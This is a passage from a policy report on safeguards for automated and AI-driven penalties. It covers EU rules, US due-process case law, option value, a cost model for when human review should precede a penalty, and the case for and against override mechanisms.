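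A few provisions protect people during the wait. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, someone who disputes the accuracy of their data can ask an organisation to stop using the data while it checks. This might prevent a second penalty based on the same mistake, but it doesn't reverse the first penalty. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, an organisation must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. That could protect people the system would otherwise penalise later, though the organisation has to recognise the danger itself.

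The best advance protection comes from an EU regulation on how platforms treat businesses, which has applied since July 2020. A marketplace that wants to end a seller's account must normally give its reasons 30 days beforehand, so the seller can object while the shop is still open. Exceptions apply for legal duties and repeated violations, and a marketplace can still suspend a seller immediately if it explains why. The Commission's omnibus would repeal most of this regulation on the ground that newer laws overlap with it. A draft committee opinion from the European Parliament (2026) argues for keeping its complaint procedures and its "safeguards against unfair suspension practices". The newer laws require reasons and an appeal, but none of them requires 30 days' notice before closing an account.

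## Choosing safeguards for a given decision

Thirty days' notice before a penalty is reasonable for an online shop, but a thief given the same notice would empty the account before the penalty took effect. Whoever sets the rules must therefore decide which penalties need a hearing first and which can take effect before the hearing. American judges have worked on this question for more than 50 years, mostly in cases about public benefits. Economists studying dams and roads have worked on a closely related problem.

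### When the hearing must come first

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New Yorkers whose welfare payments the city had stopped or planned to stop. The city's procedure was more careful than HMRC's in 2025. A caseworker had to discuss any doubts with the recipient, a supervisor had to agree, and the recipient then had seven days to object in writing to a higher official. If that official upheld the decision, payments stopped immediately. The recipient could argue the case in person only afterwards, and was repaid if they won.

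The court held that the hearing had to come before the payments stopped. Welfare recipients had nothing else to live on, so a wrong decision could take away "the very means by which to live while he waits". Someone looking for their next meal would also struggle to fight an agency. The hearing didn't have to be a full trial, but recipients had to be able to speak, question witnesses and get a decision from an official who had not taken part in the original decision. The judges accepted that the city would pay some ineligible people in the meantime and probably never recover the money. They noted that officials may act first in some emergencies, for example to seize food unfit to eat.

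The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A state agency had asked Eldridge, a disabled worker, about his health, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, told him it thought he had recovered, and invited him to send more evidence. His benefits then stopped. Eldridge argued that he was entitled to a hearing first, but the Court ruled against him by six votes to two.

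The majority set out three things to weigh:

- what the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to take it wrongly, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
- what the safeguard would cost the government, including its effect on the government's work

Disability benefits didn't depend on poverty, so the judges expected most recipients to have some other support. The decision to end benefits also rested mainly on medical reports, which doctors can explain in writing. The judges therefore saw less need for a hearing before benefits stopped, even though getting a decision through a hearing took more than a year.

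The Supreme Court was rightly cautious about reversal rates in Mathews v. Eldridge. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that 58.6% of the decisions people took to a hearing were overturned. Of all benefit denials, 12.2% were reversed, or 3.3% excluding reversals the agency made itself at an earlier stage, usually within about two months.

The judgment is weakest in its treatment of losses during the wait. The majority reasoned that a claimant who won would receive full back payment, but that would not have returned the Eldridges' house. Justice William Brennan pointed out in his dissent that creditors had already taken the couple's home and furniture, and that they and their children were sleeping in one bed.

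*Mathews* left open what to do when a warning would defeat the purpose of acting. In *Sutton v. City of Milwaukee*, Judge Posner (1982) considered a claim by drivers who wanted a hearing before the city towed their illegally parked cars. He restated the *Mathews* test as a comparison of a safeguard's benefit with its cost. The benefit is the value of what the person could lose, multiplied by the probability that an official mistake will destroy it without the safeguard. A towed driver usually loses only a few hours' use of the car, and police seldom make mistakes about parking. A driver who received a warning would simply move the car, so requiring one would end towing.

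Abandoned cars are different because nobody is about to move them, and Milwaukee had agreed to give notice before towing them. For the same reason, the U.S. Supreme Court held in a 1993 case about a house that the government should normally give notice and a hearing before seizing land, which "cannot abscond". Even when the hearing can come afterwards, it can't be delayed indefinitely. In *City of Los Angeles v. David* (2003), the Court accepted a 30-day wait for a hearing after towing, but only money was at stake.

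*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that *Goldberg*'s requirement of a prior hearing should apply to governments' algorithmic decisions. This is sound for payments people live on. If the requirement covered every automated decision, a bank would have to hold a hearing before blocking a stolen card.

### What waiting is worth

In *Goldberg*, the prior hearing protected the recipient. Economists have found another reason to postpone irreversible steps that applies even to someone who cares only about the total result. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied plans for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will choose irreversible projects too often. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher reached a similar conclusion the same year.

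Suppose damming a valley would be worth 100 to the public. Preserving it will turn out to be worth either 180 or nothing, with equal chances, and scientists will know which within a year. Preservation is worth 90 on average, so a government that compares averages builds the dam. If it waits for the scientists, it can preserve the valley if that is worth 180 and build the dam otherwise, which gives an average of 140. The extra 40 is the option value. Waiting makes sense if the public would lose less than that from a year without the dam.

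Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If K is the later value of keeping the valley, D is the later value of damming it, and E means the average over everything that might happen, then:

Option value = E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D])

The value of waiting is the average result of choosing after the facts are in, minus the result of choosing now. It is never negative, but it is zero if nobody will learn anything by waiting. A platform that stores a banned account for nine months therefore gains nothing from the delay unless somebody looks at new evidence during that time.

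*Metis AI* (2026) applies this work to AI and argues that systems built to maximise expected value will give too little weight to keeping options open. This is true of a system that treats each case as a single choice. An expected-value calculation can give open options their proper weight if it includes the later decision, as the calculation of the 140 in the example does.

### A model of when to act

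The following illustrative model combines these considerations, using invented numbers. It builds on *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration* (Posner, 1973), which argued that legal procedure should minimise the cost of mistakes plus the cost of the procedure itself. Under this rule, a legal system would not spend an extra dollar to prevent 99 cents' worth of mistakes.

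| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the person broke the rule | Varies |
| B | Harm that the penalty prevents if they did | 100 |
| T | An innocent person's loss before any correction | 20 |
| P | Their further loss if nobody ever corrects the mistake | 1,000 |
| r | Chance that somebody corrects it | 0.9 or 0 |

The average harm from a wrongful penalty is W = T + (1 − r)P, where T is the harm done even if the mistake is corrected, P is the additional harm if it is not, and r is the share of mistakes that are corrected. If T is 20 and P is 1,000, W is 120 when nine in ten mistakes are corrected and 1,020 when none are.

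Acting without review does more good than harm if pB > (1 − p)W, where p is the probability that the action is right, B is the benefit if it is right, and W is the expected harm if it is wrong. This means that p must be above W / (B + W). The threshold is 0.55 when 90% of mistakes are undone (r = 0.9) and 0.91 when none are (r = 0). An organisation that reliably undoes its mistakes can therefore act on much weaker evidence than one that can't undo them.

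Now suppose a person could review the case first. The reviewer catches a share s of the wrongful penalties and costs c per case. A share x of B is lost, because violators do harm during the delay and because the reviewer lets some of them go. If the organisation would otherwise act immediately, review pays when:

(1 − p)sW > c + pBx

The left side is the harm to innocent people that the review prevents. If p is 0.95, s is 0.6, c is 2 and x is 0.1, the right side is 11.5. The left side is 30.6 if mistakes are permanent but only 3.6 if nine in ten are corrected. With the same evidence and the same reviewer, a checkpoint is therefore justified in the first case but not in the second.

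*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses a related model to find the highest price at which human review still reduces total costs. In this example, the organisation should pay up to 21.1 for each review of a permanent penalty. For the correctable penalty, even free review would raise total costs, because the delay costs 9.5, which is more than the review would save.

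Review can also make a penalty worthwhile when the evidence would be too weak to act on alone. With the same numbers, the best choice depends on p as follows:

| | Nine in ten mistakes corrected | No mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Don't penalise | Below 36% | Below 82% |
| Review first | 36% to 85% | 82% to 98% |
| Penalise immediately | Above 85% | Above 98% |

If delay loses everything (x = 1), prior review is useless because the harm will have happened before the reviewer finishes. The organisation has to act before review or not at all, so it should choose an action it can undo, such as a hold. If somebody is certain to review the hold and lift it when it is mistaken, r is 1, W is only T, and the threshold falls to 0.17. Once the hold is in place, waiting does little harm, so a person can examine the final disposition without rushing.

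*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a simpler rule for AI agents. An agent should ask a person whenever it is unsure of success, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a budget. This is a reasonable default, but irreversibility alone is a poor reason to interrupt someone, because some irreversible actions, such as deleting a temporary file, do no harm.

### Four decisions

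**Removing spam.** Suppose a spam post does $1 of harm, a wrongful removal costs the post's author $2, and about 98% of the posts the filter removes are spam. A reviewer who catches 60% of the mistakes prevents about two cents of harm per post reviewed, but a minute of the reviewer's time might cost 50 cents. The platform should remove the posts automatically, offer an appeal, and check a sample of the removals.

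**Deleting an account.** Once a platform has hidden an account, erasing it prevents little further harm. Suppose erasure saves $5 in storage and privacy risk, but an innocent owner would lose $10,000 worth of photographs, messages and customer contacts. The platform would have to be 99.95% sure before erasing the account. If it is 95% sure and a reviewer catches 60% of the mistakes, the expected loss to innocent owners is still $200 per account, so one review isn't enough. The waiting period and data download in the bakery example reduce that loss by raising r and lowering P. For a fake account that a spammer made this morning, P is close to zero and software can handle the deletion alone.

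**Recovering or stopping benefits.** HMRC's figures allow a rough test without putting invented prices on the harms. Suspending payments before review is worthwhile only if W, the harm of wrongly cutting off an eligible family, is less than p / (1 − p) times B, the harm of continuing to pay an ineligible one during the enquiry. Here p is the share of suspended families who were ineligible. In the 2024 pilot, that was 2,245 of 3,656, so W had to be less than 1.6 times B. In the 2025 rollout, without the payroll check, the multiple fell to about 0.64. A month without the money very likely harms a family at least as much as a month's overpayment harms the Treasury.

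The payroll check would have caught about 38% of the wrongful suspensions at little cost. x is also small, because an agency can usually collect a debt as easily next month as this month. Checking first is therefore the better choice under almost any plausible numbers.

Caputo argues that AI could improve agencies' first decisions, explain refusals in language people understand and make appeals easier to bring. Clearer explanations and easier appeals would raise r, but automation bias would lower s.

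**Freezing stolen funds.** A thief can move money on a blockchain in seconds, so x is close to 1 and an immediate hold is the only useful response. But a hold does little harm only if T is small, so a quick review after the freeze matters as much as the power to freeze. If the freeze will make a business miss its payroll, T might be 1,000 instead of 20, and the threshold for freezing the wallet rises from 0.17 to 0.91.

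### Where the numbers mislead

Organisations rarely know p. Suppose a vendor puts it at 0.95 but the true value is 0.80. In the example, if nine in ten mistakes get corrected, acting without review then yields an expected net gain of 56 instead of 89. If no mistakes get corrected, it yields an expected loss of 124 instead of a gain of 44. Reversibility therefore reduces the harm from overestimating p, which is a good reason to make decisions reversible even when the vendor's figures look excellent.

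Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested a similar rule on software that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. They assigned a penalty of 1 to an expert review, 3 to a false alarm and 100 to a missed warm day. If the expert is always right, a prediction of safe water should go to review when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a prediction of danger when that chance is above 33%.

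The researchers trained a second model to estimate those chances. It ranked the software's mistakes slightly better than a simple rule based on the software's own confidence, but its decisions cost more, 0.567 a day against 0.416. It had to recognise risks of around 1% after training on only 1,195 days, and it sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% for the simple rule. When the researchers moved the system to ten other river stations, it flagged every case as unfamiliar and sent them all to experts. Sending every case to experts was the cheapest policy at eight of those stations, but only if the experts made no mistakes and had unlimited time.

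A bank's fraud team faces the same difficulty as the salmon study, since it has few confirmed mistakes to learn from and criminals keep changing their methods. Yu and colleagues also show that review improves accuracy only if reviewers are right more often than the software on the cases they receive. In their test, reviewers needed an accuracy of about 93%.

The model also treats each mistake as separate, but a faulty update can wrongly ban 10,000 people in an afternoon. If staff can handle 50 appeals a day, the last person waits 200 days, so the number of errors itself makes T and r worse. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) makes this point about American food benefits, where a claimant can lose a fair chance to respond because nobody answers the telephone, even though no single rule is unlawful. An organisation should estimate r from the share of all wronged people, including those who gave up,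 who got a correction, and should test it for a bad week as well as an ordinary one.

The software and whatever checks it can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. These are older models, and the 60% figure doesn't measure how often two models fail on the same case, but it supports the worry about letting AI decide appeals against AI decisions.

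Posner's method requires a price for every mistake, at least in principle, but some harms are hard to price. In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, Mashaw criticised *Mathews* for concentrating on technique and neglecting the values that due process is supposed to protect. For example, a claimant may mind being called a fraud more than losing the money, and a refund would not address that harm.

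The organisation often doesn't need an exact value for T. In the example with a 90% chance of correction, prior review becomes the better choice once T exceeds about 283. The organisation can ask whether losing an income for two months is plausibly that bad, on a scale where the harm it wants to prevent is 100. The same question is easy to answer for an eviction. The organisation also shouldn't assume that later compensation will cover T. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) reports that Michigan's $20 million settlement covered about 3,000 claimants. The state had concluded that roughly 21,000 automated fraud findings were wrong, though some of the people accused may never have lost any money.

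The most serious objection is that adding up costs can justify treating innocent people very badly. If B is 10,000 and W is 120, the threshold falls to about 1.2%. At that level of suspicion, an organisation would penalise 83 innocent people for every violator. Each of those people could fairly say that benefiting others did not justify the penalty. Even in *Mathews*, the judges wrote that financial cost alone should not decide the matter.

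Some protections should therefore be guaranteed before the model is applied. Everyone should learn what they are accused of and have a chance to answer, and nobody should permanently lose a livelihood or essential income before a person has considered that answer. These minimum rights cost money, and the majority in *Mathews* was right that the money may come from other claimants, which is a reason to keep the list short. Decision-makers can then use the model to help choose what to add.

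An organisation should make these choices in advance for whole classes of decisions. In Milwaukee, a lower court had allowed towing without notice only in an "emergency", which it said included a blocked driveway but not a blocked loading zone. Posner objected that traffic officers would have to make constitutional judgments at the kerb. A moderator with 50 seconds per case is no better placed to estimate p, T and r.

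### The case for leaving no override

Supporters of unstoppable code dispute the assumption, made so far in this report, that somebody should be able to intervene. They have better reasons than the slogan suggests.

Their best argument is about commitment. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that people are especially sensitive to risk when they can't recover their investment, which makes stable and credible policy important. Suppose an investor can turn 100 into 130, but sees a 25% chance that a council will later change the rules and take everything. The investment is worth 97.5 on average, so she keeps her money. She and everyone who would have benefited lose out, even if the council would never have changed the rules. A promise not to interfere doesn't help much if the council can break it.

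An official who cannot make exceptions is also not worth bribing or threatening. Many shops use safes that staff can't open until a timer runs out, because a robber then gains little by threatening the cashier. If the cashier had an emergency code, a robber would have a reason to demand it. The attackers who captured Drift's security council were after a similar power to override the rules.

A rule without exceptions also treats the well-connected like everyone else. In practice, exceptions go to people who know whom to ask. Bank of America made them for customers backed by a politician or a reporter, and Ethereum's users rescued The DAO's investors but not Parity's customers. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in *Goldberg*, disliked case-by-case balancing for a similar reason, complaining that "there is nothing that indicates what tomorrow's balance will be".

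In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions than when many interact. They also respond to the worry that a shared algorithm would shut the same people out everywhere, pointing out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without whichever algorithms the employers use.

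These arguments are reasons to judge an override by everything people will do with it over 20 years, rather than by the one sympathetic case that prompts someone to ask for it. The victims of a rigid rule can usually tell their story, but the people who will suffer when someone abuses the override can't, because they don't yet know who they are.

This is a strong case for limiting overrides, but a weaker one for having none. The investor who fears a council should fear an uncorrectable bug just as much, since a 25% chance of losing everything to faulty code also makes her investment worth 97.5. Nobody could change the DAO's code, and its investors lost more than a quarter of their ether in six hours. She needs the total risk to be low, and a council that can only pause a transfer, on published grounds and for a fixed time, may achieve that.

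Without an override, people can still bribe whoever writes the rule, sets the threshold or supplies the data. The Kelp thieves didn't need to corrupt an official, because they could deceive the only verifier the software relied on. The shop's timer works well because the safe only has to stay shut, but it would be a poor design for a door that people behind it may need opened.

Equal treatment depends on what the software can take into account. Robodebt averaged everyone's income in the same way, which was fair to people with steady wages and ruinous for students. An override that corrects the rule for everyone in the same position makes treatment more equal. Without a formal override, some people can usually still get decisions reversed informally. Meta told Camille Hanson that she could not request another review, while other users got their accounts back after a journalist called. A published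 override procedure gives people without a journalist's help the same chance of getting a decision reversed.

Hedden and Raghavan's point about jobs also doesn't apply to enforcement, because the number of people who lose isn't fixed. Twenty banks can all refuse the same customer without anyone else gaining an account. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Around 20% of applicants received no interview when each employer used a randomly selected language model, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random.

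A rule without an override can still be the right choice when the facts are exact, everyone affected has understood and agreed to the rule, and no one can lose much. An online auction that closes at noon is an example. If the organiser could accept a bid at 12:01, bidders would have to worry that the organiser might make exceptions for people they knew. AI enforcement almost never meets these conditions, because the system has to estimate whether the person did anything wrong.
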